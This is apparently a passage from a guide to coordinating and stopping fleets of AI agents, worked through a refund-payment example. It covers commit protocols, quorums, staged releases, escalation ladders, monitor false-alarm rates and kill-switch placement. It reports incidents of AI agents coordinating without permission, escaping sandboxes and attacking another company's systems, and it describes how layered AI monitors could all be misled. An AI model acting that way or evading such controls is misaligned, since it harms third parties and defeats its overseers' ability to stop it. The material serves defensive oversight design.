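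Confirmations are still useful, even though they cannot give certainty. If they also get through 99.9% of the time, then after one attempt the supplier will be missing, on average, about one confirmation from an agent that never received the release and one from an agent that is already paying customers. Staff cannot tell the two apart, so they have to send the release to both again. Every copy must carry the same release number, and agents must ignore repeats. Otherwise, the agent that is already paying customers may start its list again and pay people twice.

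The supplier can also reduce the number of recipients. Halpern and Moses note that if computers base their knowledge on one shared memory, anything that all of them know is also common knowledge. Similarly, if every payment request has to pass through a single gate, one change to the gate's release record frees all 200 payment agents, and none of them needs to receive a message. With five gates, a single attempt reaches all of them with probability 0.999 to the power of 5, or 99.5%. The supplier then depends heavily on the gates, as it already did for the hold.

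### Barriers

A barrier keeps a group waiting until a condition holds, then lets every member proceed. *ZooKeeper Recipes and Solutions*, part of the manual for Apache ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates servers, describes a barrier made from a shared record. Members wait while the record exists and continue when it is deleted.

The supplier could use a barrier to keep its payment agents waiting until the record agents have finished. This suits the refunds well, because none will be paid before the corrections are done, however long they take. But if each of the 800 record agents has a 0.1% chance of crashing during the night, at least one will crash on about 55% of nights, and a single barrier would then hold up every refund.

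Smaller barriers solve most of this problem. A payment agent serves 2,000 customers, whose records come from four record agents, so it needs to wait only for those four. A crash then delays 2,000 customers instead of 400,000.

The supplier's barrier should count finished corrections. ZooKeeper can keep a list of a group's active members, and it automatically removes members that fail. If the barrier instead opened when no record agents were left on the list, a crashed agent would look the same as a finished one, and the supplier would pay its customers based on uncorrected records.

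A barrier that holds only while a record exists will also open if someone deletes the record by mistake. For payments, the supplier should have agents wait until a signed release record appears. If that record is lost, the agents keep waiting, and staff can cancel the release by withdrawing the record. If each agent checks every five seconds, the last may start almost five seconds after the first, even when the record appears to all of them at once.

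### Two-phase commit

Databases often have to make a change on several machines or on none of them. Two-phase commit is the classic method, and Gray and Lamport (2004), in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, describe how it works. (This is Jim Gray, who introduced the two generals, and not the Gray who wrote about leases.) One program acts as the coordinator:

1. The coordinator sends every member a request to prepare.
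2. Each member checks that it can do its part. If it can, it saves this fact in lasting storage and votes "prepared". After that it can no longer withdraw on its own.
3. If all members vote "prepared", the coordinator records the decision to commit and sends it to them. If a vote doesn't arrive in time, it sends an order to abort.
4. The members carry out the decision.

Two-phase commit takes 3N messages for N members, so the supplier's fleet would need 3,000. (In Gray and Lamport's version, one member starts the process by voting without being asked, which saves one message.) The need for a unanimous vote is a bigger problem than the number of messages. If each agent votes in time with probability 0.999, the fleet commits on only 37% of nights, and on the rest a single missing vote is enough to keep 400,000 customers waiting. Two-phase commit suits cases in which half a change is worse than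 none. When the supplier records a refund, for instance, the customer's balance and the company's accounts should both change or both stay as they are. With only two members, both vote in time 99.8% of the time.

Any vote should come from ordinary software that has checked specific conditions, such as whether the customer list has loaded. A model's statement that it is ready is poor evidence that it is.

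#### When the coordinator fails

Suppose the coordinator crashes after every member has voted "prepared" but before any member learns the result. The members cannot know whether it decided to commit or abort. If they guess, one may commit while another aborts, so they have to wait until someone repairs the coordinator. Engineers call this blocking. At the supplier, 1,000 agents would have refunds prepared but be unable to send or cancel them.

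Appointing a new coordinator is difficult because two programs may both claim the role. Gray and Lamport ask what a member should do in that case, and argue that preventing it is as hard as the original problem. Their Paxos Commit protocol uses 2F + 1 coordinators and can proceed as long as F + 1 of them are working, so the supplier could lose two of five.

Three-phase commit adds a round of messages between the vote and the final decision. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) explains that with this extra round, the coordinator doesn't have to wait for a crashed member after recording its decision. It also says that ordinary two-phase commit is often preferable if each member is a group of machines that can survive a failure. According to *Consus* (2016), Google's Spanner database uses two-phase commit across groups of this kind.

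None of these methods makes members act at the same moment. Gray and Lamport's rules allow them to commit in any order, and Halpern and Moses describe a "window of vulnerability" in which some parts of a database have made a change and others have not. If timing also matters, the coordinator can include a starting time, calculated with the formula above, in the commit message. Staff can cancel until the coordinator records its decision to commit. After that, the protocol does not allow an abort, so staff have to stop the agents instead.

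### Quorum rules and members that send conflicting messages

Gray and Lamport assume that a failed machine simply stops working. In that case 2f + 1 members can reach a decision even if f of them fail, because the other f + 1 are still a majority. A faulty or compromised member may do something worse, such as sending "release" to half the group and "hold" to the other half. Lamport and colleagues prove that agreement then requires:

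n ≥ 3f + 1

Here n is the number of members and f is the number that may send conflicting messages. A group needs four members to tolerate one such member and seven to tolerate two.

Three members are not enough to handle one traitor. Suppose a commander orders Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 reports having been told to retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases. Since the commander may be loyal, Lieutenant 1 has to attack. But if the commander is the traitor, Lieutenant 2 reasons the same way and retreats, so the two loyal lieutenants do different things. With a third lieutenant, each can compare three reports of the order and follow the majority, so one traitor can no longer make the loyal lieutenants act differently.

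Agreeing on an approximate time is no easier than agreeing on an exact one. Lamport and colleagues show that generals who only have to attack within ten minutes of one another still need more than two-thirds of their number to be loyal. An operator therefore cannot avoid this requirement by having agents settle on a rough starting time among themselves.

A quorum is the number of members that must approve before a decision counts. With 3f + 1 members, a quorum of 2f + 1 is large enough to prevent contradictory decisions. Any two quorums overlap in at least this many members:

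2(2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1

Suppose there are 3f + 1 controllers, at most f of them faulty, and the supplier acts on a command only after 2f + 1 controllers approve it. Any two groups of that size share at least f + 1 members, so at least one shared member is honest, and an honest member will not approve both "release 47" and "cancel 47". With four controllers and one possible fault, the supplier would require three approvals.

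Digital signatures make the task easier because members can compare the orders they receive and detect any member that signed two contradictory ones. Pease, Shostak and Lamport found in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980) that 2f + 1 members are then enough. These results assume that messages between honest members arrive, so a quorum does not solve the two generals problem.

#### Letting the agents vote

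A fleet of 1,000 agents meets the condition with f = 333, since 3 × 333 + 1 = 1,000. But their faults may not be independent, because all 1,000 run the same model. One misleading document could make far more than 333 of them vote the wrong way. Four controllers with different software and different administrators would be a much better safeguard than a vote of the whole fleet.

Language models also have trouble following a voting procedure. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had groups of agents try to agree on a number between 0 and 50, with no reason to prefer any number. Only 41.6% of the 600 runs without saboteurs ended in valid agreement within 50 rounds. Groups of 4 succeeded 46.6% of the time, and groups of 16 succeeded 33.3% of the time. Most failed groups ran out of time instead of settling on a wrong value. The larger of the two models succeeded more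 often, but merely warning its agents that saboteurs might be present cut its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

A simple program around the agents can help them agree much more often. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, gave 15 honest agents a similar task and added varying numbers of saboteurs. The agents often failed to agree even when n was at least 3f + 1. When the researchers added a filter that discarded the f highest and f lowest proposals before each agent chose its next number, agreement rose to about 100%. The filter also worked when the researchers set f too high, which is useful because an operator rarely knows how many agents are faulty.

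Both experiments used small models, and Anand and Pappas ran only 10 to 30 trials per setting. Their saboteurs also pushed towards extreme numbers, which are what the filter removes. Larger models may well do better, but there is little reason to have a model count votes when a few lines of code can count them exactly.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports a much more favourable result. On school mathematics problems, groups of seven agents kept their consensus in most network layouts, even when up to six members were malicious. However, each honest agent could work out the answer by itself, whereas an agent has to rely on what others tell it to know whether the finance director has approved a release.

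### When agents need to start together

Most fleets do not need a simultaneous start. The supplier's refunds go better if the corrections come first, and a few seconds between one payment agent and the next make no difference. A simultaneous start matters more if an agent that starts early gains at the others' expense, or if people would otherwise see contradictory information. If agents changed the electricity tariff on the website at midnight and in the call centre at 00:10, customers would get different prices online and by phone for ten minutes.

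Even then, the agents may not need to act together. They could enter the approved tariff during the afternoon, marked "valid from midnight", and both systems would switch by their own clocks. Staff would have several hours before the switch to check or cancel the entries.

Stock exchanges have a harder version of the problem. In the United States, the same share trades on several exchanges, one of which is its primary listing exchange. After a sharp price movement, the primary exchange can pause trading in that share everywhere. Under the LULD Plan, the exchanges' joint rules for these pauses, a pause lasts five minutes and can be extended by another five, after which "all markets may resume trading".

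All the exchanges stop together, but a later amendment requires one to reopen first. According to Markets Media, no other exchange may reopen a share until the primary exchange has done so. This brings buyers and sellers together in one place for the first trade. If a dozen exchanges reopened at the same instant, each with a few of the waiting orders, they could easily start at a dozen different prices.

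To resume trading in a share, the exchanges need a minimum time to pass, the primary exchange to reopen, and a message with the new price bands, the limits within which the share may trade. A January notice in the Federal Register (2017), the US government's official journal, says no exchange may resume without these bands. A March notice in the Federal Register (2017) proposed that the shared data service send the primary exchange's reopening information to everyone.

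Similarly, under the UTP Plan, which governs shared market data, a primary exchange that halts trading in a share for regulatory reasons also decides when trading resumes. Other exchanges may trade the share only once the primary exchange has cleared it, according to MIAX's *SR PEARL 2026 27 Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2026). They don't vote on when to resume, so they need no quorum, but a fault at the primary exchange could keep them all waiting.

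The exchanges' rules also cover reopenings that do not go to plan. PolicyRisk's *Nasdaq Adds Price Protections for Stock Trading Halts* reports that a share on Nasdaq does not reopen if its calculated price falls outside limits first set about 10% either side of a reference price. Instead, the exchange widens the limits and waits another five minutes. The January 2017 notice also sets out another way to calculate the price bands if a technical fault prevents the primary exchange from producing a reopening price. The supplier needs a similar written exception for a night when its coordinator is down, because staff who have to invent one at 02:00 may release the fleet without the usual checks.

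## Releasing in stages and escalating when something looks wrong

In a staged release, an operator first releases a small share of the fleet and adds more agents only after set checks. The supplier could release two of the 200 payment agents at 02:00, check their refunds, and release the others only if nothing looks wrong. The refunds would finish later, but a fault that would have reached 400,000 customers may reach only a few thousand.

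### Planning the stages

The supplier should plan the stages before the night begins. If staff choose the criteria while results are coming in, they may choose ones that the results already meet. The plan has five parts:

- The first group should resemble the rest of the fleet. Engineers often call it a canary, after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas. Two agents that serve only customers with simple accounts would reveal little about the others.
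- The waiting time has to be longer than a fault takes to show. If the bank returns failed refunds after an hour, ten quiet minutes prove very little.
- The measures must be able to catch silent errors. The bank returns a refund sent to an account that does not exist, but it may deliver one sent to a stranger. Staff therefore also need to compare a sample of refunds with the customers' original details.
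- The criterion for widening the release needs a minimum number of refunds as well as a rate. One return among 20 refunds is 5%, and even at the supplier's usual rate of 0.2% there is about a 4% chance of at least one.
- The rollback is the way back to the earlier state. Staff can reverse the record agents' corrections, but for refunds they can only stop sending them and try to recover the money.

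If the program that collects the measures breaks down, the supplier should not widen the release, because the supplier would see no errors even if there were many.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that testing before release has a limit because a model may recognise the test and behave differently in real use, though not always worse. OpenAI found that models prone to "metagaming", roughly reasoning about the test itself, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the supplier can use tests to choose a model. But it needs a first group to find out how the agents behave with real customers and a real bank.

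### How much a first group can reveal

Suppose a fault occurs in a share p of runs, independently each time. The chance that n runs all escape it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing it at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a fault occurs in 1 run in 1,000, an operator has a 9.5% chance of seeing it in 100 runs and a 95% chance in 3,000. For a rare fault with probability p per run, the operator needs about 3/p runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

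The table shows what the supplier could learn if it widened the release from 2 payment agents to 10, then 50, then all 200. Each refund counts as one run.

| Payment agents released | Refunds when they finish | Chance of having seen a 1-in-1,000 fault | Chance of having seen a 1-in-10,000 fault | Pairs of agents running together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 | 98.2% | 33.0% | 1 |
| 10 | 20,000 | over 99.9% | 86.5% | 45 |
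| 50 | 100,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 1,225 |
| 200 | 400,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 19,900 |

A fault that affects 1 refund in 10,000 would misdirect about 40 refunds in a full release. It would probably not show up with only the first two agents running, but it probably would with the first ten, which would misdirect about two refunds.

These figures depend on what counts as a run. Suppose 1 agent in 100 misreads its instructions at the start and then gets all of its 2,000 refunds wrong. For that fault, each agent counts as one run, so testing two agents has only a 2% chance of revealing it. The formula also assumes somebody notices every error. If the checks catch only half of them, the supplier needs twice as many runs.

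### Faults that appear only in a larger group

Even a long trial with ten agents can miss a fault that arises when many agents interact. Suppose any two payment agents have a 1-in-10,000 chance per night of interfering with each other, for example by changing the same entry in the shared list at the same moment. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so the chance of at least one conflict in a night is about 0.4%. With 50 agents it is 11.5%, and with all 200 it is 86%. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, so a first group with 5% of the agents has only about 0.2% of the pairs.

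Other faults depend on the total load. If each agent sends one request every five seconds, 50 agents send 10 requests a second and 200 agents send 40. A bank that accepts 30 a second would handle the load until the last stage. In the July 2026 case, agents coordinated without permission through a service they shared, so a trial of one isolated agent would not have revealed the coordination.

To reduce this risk, the supplier can treat each stage as the first trial at that size and give it a full waiting time, even if the previous stage went perfectly. It can release each payment agent together with the four record agents that prepare its customers, so that the first group also tests the handover between them. It can also run all 1,000 agents against a copy of the bank's system, although the copy may not have the real system's limits.

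The supplier could also run at most 50 payment agents at once and work through the customers in four shifts, so that the fleet never reaches an untested size. But at one refund every five seconds, each shift would take nearly three hours, and the refunds would not be finished by morning.

### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

The security company CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a program that runs on customers' computers and looks for attacks. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows machines around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many organisations that run critical services use CrowdStrike.

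CrowdStrike already released some of its updates in stages. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new versions of the program itself went first to the company's own computers, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the company had a faster route for files that describe new attack techniques, which it classed as configuration data rather than code. An automatic validator checked these files, and the company then sent them to customers without stages.

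CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the fault got through the company's checks. The definition for one type of file listed 21 input fields, but the program on customers' machines supplied only 20. For months this did no harm, because every file of that type accepted any value in the 21st field, so the program never needed to read it. One of the files sent on 19 July required a particular value there. The program tried to read a 21st value, read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. The validator had approved the file because it also assumed 21 inputs.

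CrowdStrike decided to send the file based on a stress test from March, its trust in the validator and the success of four earlier files of the same type. None of those four files had used the 21st field, so n in the detection formula was zero for this fault, no matter how many millions of machines had run them. Similarly, a supplier whose agents had handled refunds to domestic accounts perfectly for months would know very little about how they would handle refunds to foreign accounts.

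A staged release would probably have caught the fault almost at once. An affected machine crashed the next time Windows sent Falcon a certain kind of routine notification, so even ten machines would very likely have been enough to reveal it. Instead, CrowdStrike made the file available to every machine that came online between 04:09 and 05:27 UTC, when it withdrew the file.

Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it, but heise online's *One year after the Crowdstrike disaster* points out that it did not restore those already stuck in a restart loop. On 29 July, CrowdStrike reported that the number of connected Windows machines was about 99% of its level before the update, which was within the normal weekly variation of about 1%.

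CrowdStrike responded by releasing these files in stages too. A new file now goes to a first group of machines and then to successively wider "rings". After each step, the company collects data for a set time and withdraws the file if it detects problems. According to SecurityWeek, CrowdStrike vice president Adam Meyers told a US House of Representatives subcommittee that the gradual release was in use. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that customers can set different schedules for test machines, workstations and critical systems, or keep a machine on a particular version. Falcon can also detect repeated crashes and automatically put a machine into a safe mode. These descriptions all come from the company.

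Operators of agents can easily make a similar mistake. A new sentence in the agents' instructions or a new tool on their list is not code either, but it can change what all 1,000 instances do. The supplier should release such changes in stages, even when they look too small to need it. Urgent changes are harder to stage. CrowdStrike had a fast route because attackers move quickly, and waiting a day between rings leaves most customers unprotected for that day. For an urgent change, the supplier could shorten the wait to a few minutes but still release to a first group before everyone else.

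### An escalation ladder

If the measures get worse during a release, the supplier has more choices than carrying on or stopping everything. An escalation ladder is a fixed series of responses, each with its own trigger. For the refund fleet, it could have five rungs:

1. Watch: staff inspect more refunds, but the agents work as before.
2. Slow down: each payment agent may send one refund a minute instead of twelve.
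3. Remove tools: agents may still read records and prepare refunds, but the gate refuses any change to bank details and any refund above 200 euros.
4. Pause: the gate refuses all actions, while the agents keep running and remember their work.
5. Stop: the supplier withdraws the credentials and ends the processes.

The steps are ordered by how much they disrupt the work. Slowing agents down disrupts it little and gives staff time to investigate. If they need ten minutes, each agent will issue 10 more refunds in that time instead of 120. A paused agent can continue from where it was, but after a stop somebody has to work out what the agent had finished.

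A serious trigger should lead straight to a high rung. If a single refund goes to an account that doesn't belong to one of the supplier's customers, staff should pause the payment agents immediately. If they had to spend ten minutes on each rung, they would take 40 minutes to get from watching to stopping. Each trigger also needs a named person who may act on it and a default action in case that person does not answer.

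OpenAI's products already have parts of such a ladder. For models that work for a long time on one task, OpenAI describes a monitor that can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. The monitor checks the whole course of the work as well as single actions. For software developers who use OpenAI's models, the availability of automatic stopping can depend on how their programs send requests. If the format lets the monitoring system recognise later steps of the same conversation, it can block them. With some other requests it can only send an alert. Requests through the Chat Completions interface fall outside this system, though other safety checks still apply.

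#### Coming back down

The ladder also needs rules for returning to normal work. Suppose the supplier slows its agents when 1% of refunds come back and restores full speed as soon as the figure falls below 1%. If the true rate is close to 1%, the fleet will switch back and forth all night. A lower threshold for the return, such as 0.5% for 30 minutes, prevents most of this switching.

After a pause or a stop, the operator can start again with a small group. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) gives an example from June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew two models after a US government order. Anthropic restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July after training a filter to block the demonstrated way around the models' safeguards. Perez observes that current rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect this kind of structured reopening.

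### When stopping is worth its cost

In the following formula, C is the cost of stopping, L is the loss that the fault would cause if nobody intervened, and e is the share of that loss that a stop would prevent. If the probability of harm is p, stopping prevents a loss of p × e × L on average. It is worth doing when this exceeds C, which means when:

p > C / (eL)

If C is $1 million, L is $50 million and e is 0.8, the threshold is 1 / (0.8 × 50) = 2.5%. The operator should therefore stop the fleet once the probability reaches 2.5%, even though the fleet is probably working correctly. Out of 40 stops at exactly this probability, about 39 would be unnecessary, and the operator would still break even.

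Perez uses the stop button on an escalator to illustrate two ways people get such a decision wrong. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button. He later died. The opposite mistake is to press the button without cause, since the sudden halt can injure people who were in no danger. On an escalator, failing to press the button is usually far worse, so anyone may press it.

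The 2.5% threshold compares stopping with doing nothing, but an operator with a ladder has other options. The next table keeps L at $50 million and uses invented costs for each rung. The last column gives the threshold at which each rung becomes the best choice, which is the rung's extra cost divided by the extra loss it would prevent if the fault were real.

| Response | Cost | Share of loss prevented | Best choice when the probability of harm is above |
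|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | $5,000 | 10% | 0.1% |
| Slow down | $50,000 | 30% | 0.45% |
| Remove tools | $200,000 | 50% | 1.5% |
| Pause | $500,000 | 70% | 3% |
| Stop | $1 million | 80% | 10% |

With these figures, a full stop is best only above 10%, because it costs $500,000 more than a pause and prevents only another 10% of the loss. An operator that can only stop or carry on should stop at 2.5%.

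The formula's accuracy depends on its inputs, and L is usually the hardest to estimate. If the loss could be $500 million, the simple threshold falls to 0.25%. While staff deliberate, e falls because a stop cannot prevent losses that have already happened. If half the possible loss has occurred by the time the operator acts, e drops from 0.8 to at most 0.5. The operator then needs a higher probability to justify stopping, even though stopping earlier would have been better.

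### Why most alerts can be false

An operator can use any of these thresholds only by knowing how likely harm is after an alert. Suppose 1 run in 10,000 is faulty, and a monitor flags 99% of faulty runs and 1% of healthy ones. In a million runs, it flags 99 of the 100 faulty runs and 9,999 of the 999,900 healthy ones, so only about 1% of its alerts (99 of 10,098) are correct.

An operator that stopped the fleet at every alert, at $1 million per stop, would spend about $10 billion to prevent about $4 billion in losses. After a single alert, the probability of harm is 0.98%, and the best response in the table at that probability is to slow down.

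A second check that is as accurate as the first and makes its errors independently confirms 98 of the true alerts and about 100 of the false ones. When both checks raise an alert, the probability of harm is almost 50%, and the operator should stop the agents. Slowing the agents after the first alert gives the second check time to run.

Monitoring layers are difficult to make independent in practice. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes OpenAI's layered monitoring. Probes first look for patterns in the model's internal activity. Other models then review its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript and decide whether a person needs to intervene. The probes are more independent because they rely on different evidence than the later layers do. But the reviewers and investigators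 are both AI systems that read the same text, so something misleading in it could deceive both.

The share of faulty runs also changes over time. In the first stage of a new release, perhaps 1 run in 100 is faulty. Half of the same monitor's alerts are then correct, so a single alert justifies a stop. A week later, after the supplier has fixed the common faults, the same alert may justify only slowing the work and looking more closely. An operator should therefore set stricter triggers for the first group than for a fleet that has worked well for months.

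### OpenAI's 30-minute rules

In August 2026, OpenAI published a set of escalation rules in its technical report on the July incident, in which its agents had attacked another company's systems. The rules apply to alerts from its monitoring of AI models, including during training and tests:

- OpenAI's goal is to notify its security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity comes to light. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour of the day, and those staff may end the experiment.
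- If the paged teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
- OpenAI was also working on a way to terminate tests automatically if paged staff do not respond within "a short period of time".

The second rule makes a pause the default when staff are unsure. In June, on-call staff investigated an alert about the agents and advised that the test did not need to stop. Under the new rule, they would have needed to show the alert was false.

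Such a rule is practical only if few false alerts reach the staff. With the monitor in the earlier example, they would have to clear about 101 false alerts for each real one, and any they could not clear within 30 minutes would halt some research. OpenAI was also developing severity levels that would specify the response required for each kind of behaviour, such as attempts to get round a boundary or unauthorised coordination between agents.

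Under these limits, an hour could pass between discovering the activity and pausing the agents. That may be acceptable for a research run whose agents have no direct access to the outside world. But the supplier's 200 payment agents, each sending one refund every five seconds, would send 144,000 in that time. The supplier could adopt the same rules, but it would need limits of a minute or two, and it should slow the agents as soon as the alert arrives.

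#### What has happened since August

An incident during training in September soon tested the first step. A model exploited an error in the network's settings and reached the internet. According to Business Today, the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. That is well within the 30-minute goal, although this is only one case. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October.

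It is less clear how well the stop worked. The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) says OpenAI's kill switch failed, but the Tribune's account of the incident mentions no such failure.

OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from July through its expanded monitoring system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into the other company's systems. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved the system after studying this incident, and a replay cannot test whether staff would have made the right decision. In June, staff received an alert but let the agents continue.

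The Tribune reported that by late October the monitoring covered every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and every test of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists further checks on the monitoring system, including simulated attacks and audits of current internal traffic.

In November the company announced a central service that tracks its research jobs and can stop them. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives 35 seconds as the maximum time between the decision to stop or pause a job and the end of the model's output. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that a monitoring system can send the termination request itself. The automatic termination planned in August needs this ability, but Raj does not report whether OpenAI now uses it when paged staff fail to answer. Neither Raj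 nor The Tribune mentions any change to the two 30-minute limits.

### Fixed thresholds in stock markets

Stock exchanges have long halted trading at fixed thresholds. Besides the pauses in single shares, the United States has circuit breakers for the whole market. If the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, all share trading stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% brings another 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The first two levels do not apply after 15:25, shortly before the normal close.

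The 7% rule halted trading on four days in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. The index did not fall as far as 13% on any of those days. A working group of exchanges and financial firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market and done no harm. But the industry was judging its own rules, and nobody can observe how those days would have gone without a halt.

China's circuit breaker, by contrast, lasted four trading days. It took effect in January 2016 and was designed to halt trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300 index fell 5% and to close the market for the day at 7%. The index reached both levels on 4 January, the first trading day, and again on 7 January, when the exchanges closed about half an hour after opening. The authorities suspended the rule that evening.

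China's securities regulator blamed a "magnet effect", in which prices fall faster as they near a threshold. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam had described a possible mechanism in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994). Investors who expect a halt may sell early for fear of being unable to sell later. Their sales push the price towards the threshold and make the halt more likely.

The evidence for this effect is mixed. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003), in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, studied Taiwan's stock exchange, which limited how far a share's price could move in a day. They found clear evidence that prices accelerated as they approached the upper limit, but only weak evidence that they did so near the lower limit. Abad and Pascual (2007), in *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, found no magnet effect on the Spanish exchange, where a share that reached its limit went into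 a short auction instead of being locked for the day. Both studies concern single shares, and a market-wide halt could have a different effect.

China's case fits the theory but does not prove it. The rule operated for only four days, during which the currency was weakening and investors expected a ban on sales by large shareholders to expire. After the first halt, a further fall of only 2 percentage points would close the market, so investors who wanted to sell had good reason to hurry when trading resumed. The first two American thresholds are 6 points apart.

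A fleet of agents could have a magnet effect if the agents knew the threshold and had a reason to act before it. Suppose the supplier tells its payment agents to send as many refunds as possible before a pause that begins when 3% of refunds are returned. As the rate approaches 3%, the agents would probably work faster, just when the supplier wants them to slow down. The supplier can remove that incentive by returning unfinished refunds to the queue and not telling the agents the threshold. It should also leave a wide gap between the thresholds for pausing and stopping the fleet. If it paused the fleet at 3% and stopped it at 3.2%, a few more returned refunds after the restart could trigger a full stop.

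## Stopping many agents at once

The supplier's last step is to withdraw the fleet's credentials and end its processes. A kill switch is a control that stops agents without needing their cooperation. A fleet usually runs on several companies' equipment, so each kill switch reaches only part of it.

Perez examined 1,213 recorded incidents in which AI caused harm and found no stop in about 80% of them. Where a stop would have been possible, most systems that acted as agents lacked the technical means for it. In cases of misinformation or economic harm, the means often existed but nobody had clear authority to use them. Two language models classified the incidents, so these findings are approximate.

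### Four kinds of stop

Perez distinguishes four kinds of stop. The simplest is an escalator's stop button, because the danger is visible, anyone may press the button, and stopping the steps is generally safe. People still have to know about the button. After the fatal accident near Boston, the transit authority ran a campaign to remind riders that the button was there. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July 2026, someone pressed the button within about two minutes.

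Abruptly switching off a process plant, such as an oil refinery, is dangerous because it can release the heat, pressure and reacting chemicals inside. Trained operators therefore shut it down in a set order, helped by automatic systems that close valves when a reading crosses a threshold.

Stopping one train affects the trains behind it, so drivers, signals and controllers have to work together. If a passenger on a current London Underground train pulls the alarm between stations, the brakes don't apply automatically, so the driver can carry on to the next platform, where people can get off safely. At Holland Park station in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm and saw little or no response. The alarm had worked, but nobody had told them, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. Similarly, if the supplier's staff press a stop button and see no confirmation,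 they may start unplugging servers.

Stopping many AI agents combines these difficulties. An abrupt stop can leave work half done, several companies control different parts of the system, and a capable agent may also find a way round the stop.

### Where a kill switch can act

Perez lists six places where someone can stop a running agent: the model, the connections to its tools, the server that runs the agent's software, the servers that run the model, the processors, and the power supply. The table adds credentials and the network, which Perez discusses as ways to stop the software.

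| Where the stop acts | What stops | What can continue | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | New output | Instructions the model has already issued | Model provider |
| Model's servers | Answers to the agents' requests | The agent's software and its earlier tool calls | Model provider |
| Agent's server | The software on that server | A new copy on another server | Operator or cloud company |
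| Credentials | Requests that need the credential | Requests with access tokens that are still valid | Operator or the company that issues them |
| Tools | Use of the blocked tool | Retries, or another tool that does the same job | Operator |
| Network | Traffic over the blocked connection | Work on the agent's own server | Operator or cloud company |
| Processors | Computing on those chips | Software on other machines | Chip maker or regulator |
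| Power | Everything on that equipment | Effects in other systems | Data centre or electricity company |

Suppose the model provider stops the model at 03:05. The agents get no new output, but a harness that has just received a refund request from the model can still send it to the bank. Some operators also configure the harness to switch to a second model when the first fails, so the refunds might continue after a short delay. If the provider stops the model for all its customers, many unrelated services stop too.

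Shutting down an agent's server stops the software running on it. But many hosting systems automatically replace a program that disappears, even if someone stopped it deliberately, because they treat the stop as a crash. Staff may therefore shut down 100 agents and find 100 new ones running a few seconds later.

#### Credentials and a commercial kill switch

Withdrawing a credential may not stop payments immediately. Many systems exchange a long-lived credential for a temporary access token, which other systems may accept without checking with the issuer again.

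Okta, which sells software for managing logins, offers a kill switch for AI agents. According to its documentation, an administrator must manually disable the agent's record, the linked application and the server that authorises it. The agent then cannot obtain new tokens, but any it already has remain valid until they expire or the administrator revokes them. If the supplier's tokens lasted an hour, its 200 payment agents could send another 144,000 refunds after someone had used the switch.

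Okta's switch does not yet operate automatically when an agent breaks a rule or behaves unusually, but the company plans to add automatic triggers. Until then, it tells customers who need a nearly immediate response to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for staff. The machinery standard ISO 13850, which Perez quotes, requires an emergency stop to take "a single human action". An operator could come closer to this by writing a script that disables all three components and revokes the tokens with one command. The operator would need to test the script regularly, because a change in any of the four steps could break it.

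#### Off-switches in the hardware

Some researchers want to build stopping controls into the processors that run AI models. Perez describes a 2024 proposal by Aarne, Fist and Withers for "operating licenses", under which a security module would let a chip work only as long as someone kept renewing its licence key. Petrie and Aarne proposed firmware (the basic software built into a device) that would need occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator.

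Like leases, these controls need no stop order, so they could work even if nobody knew which agents were running on a chip. This also makes them very blunt. A chip that runs the supplier's agents may also run a hospital's, and a fault in the renewal service could stop both. Perez points out that everything depends on who decides whether to renew a licence, and on what evidence. Today's export controls restrict who can acquire advanced chips but do not switch off chips that somebody already has.

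#### Using several controls together

An operator can make a stop more reliable by using more than one control. Suppose withdrawing credentials fails to cut off a given payment agent once in 1,000 attempts. With 200 agents, there is an 18% chance that at least one keeps making payments. If staff also block the agents' network access, and the block fails equally often but independently, the chance falls to about 0.02%.

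The two controls have to be separate for this to work. If staff need the same administrator account for both and that account is locked, they can't use either control on any agent.

### Why stopping the orchestrator is not enough

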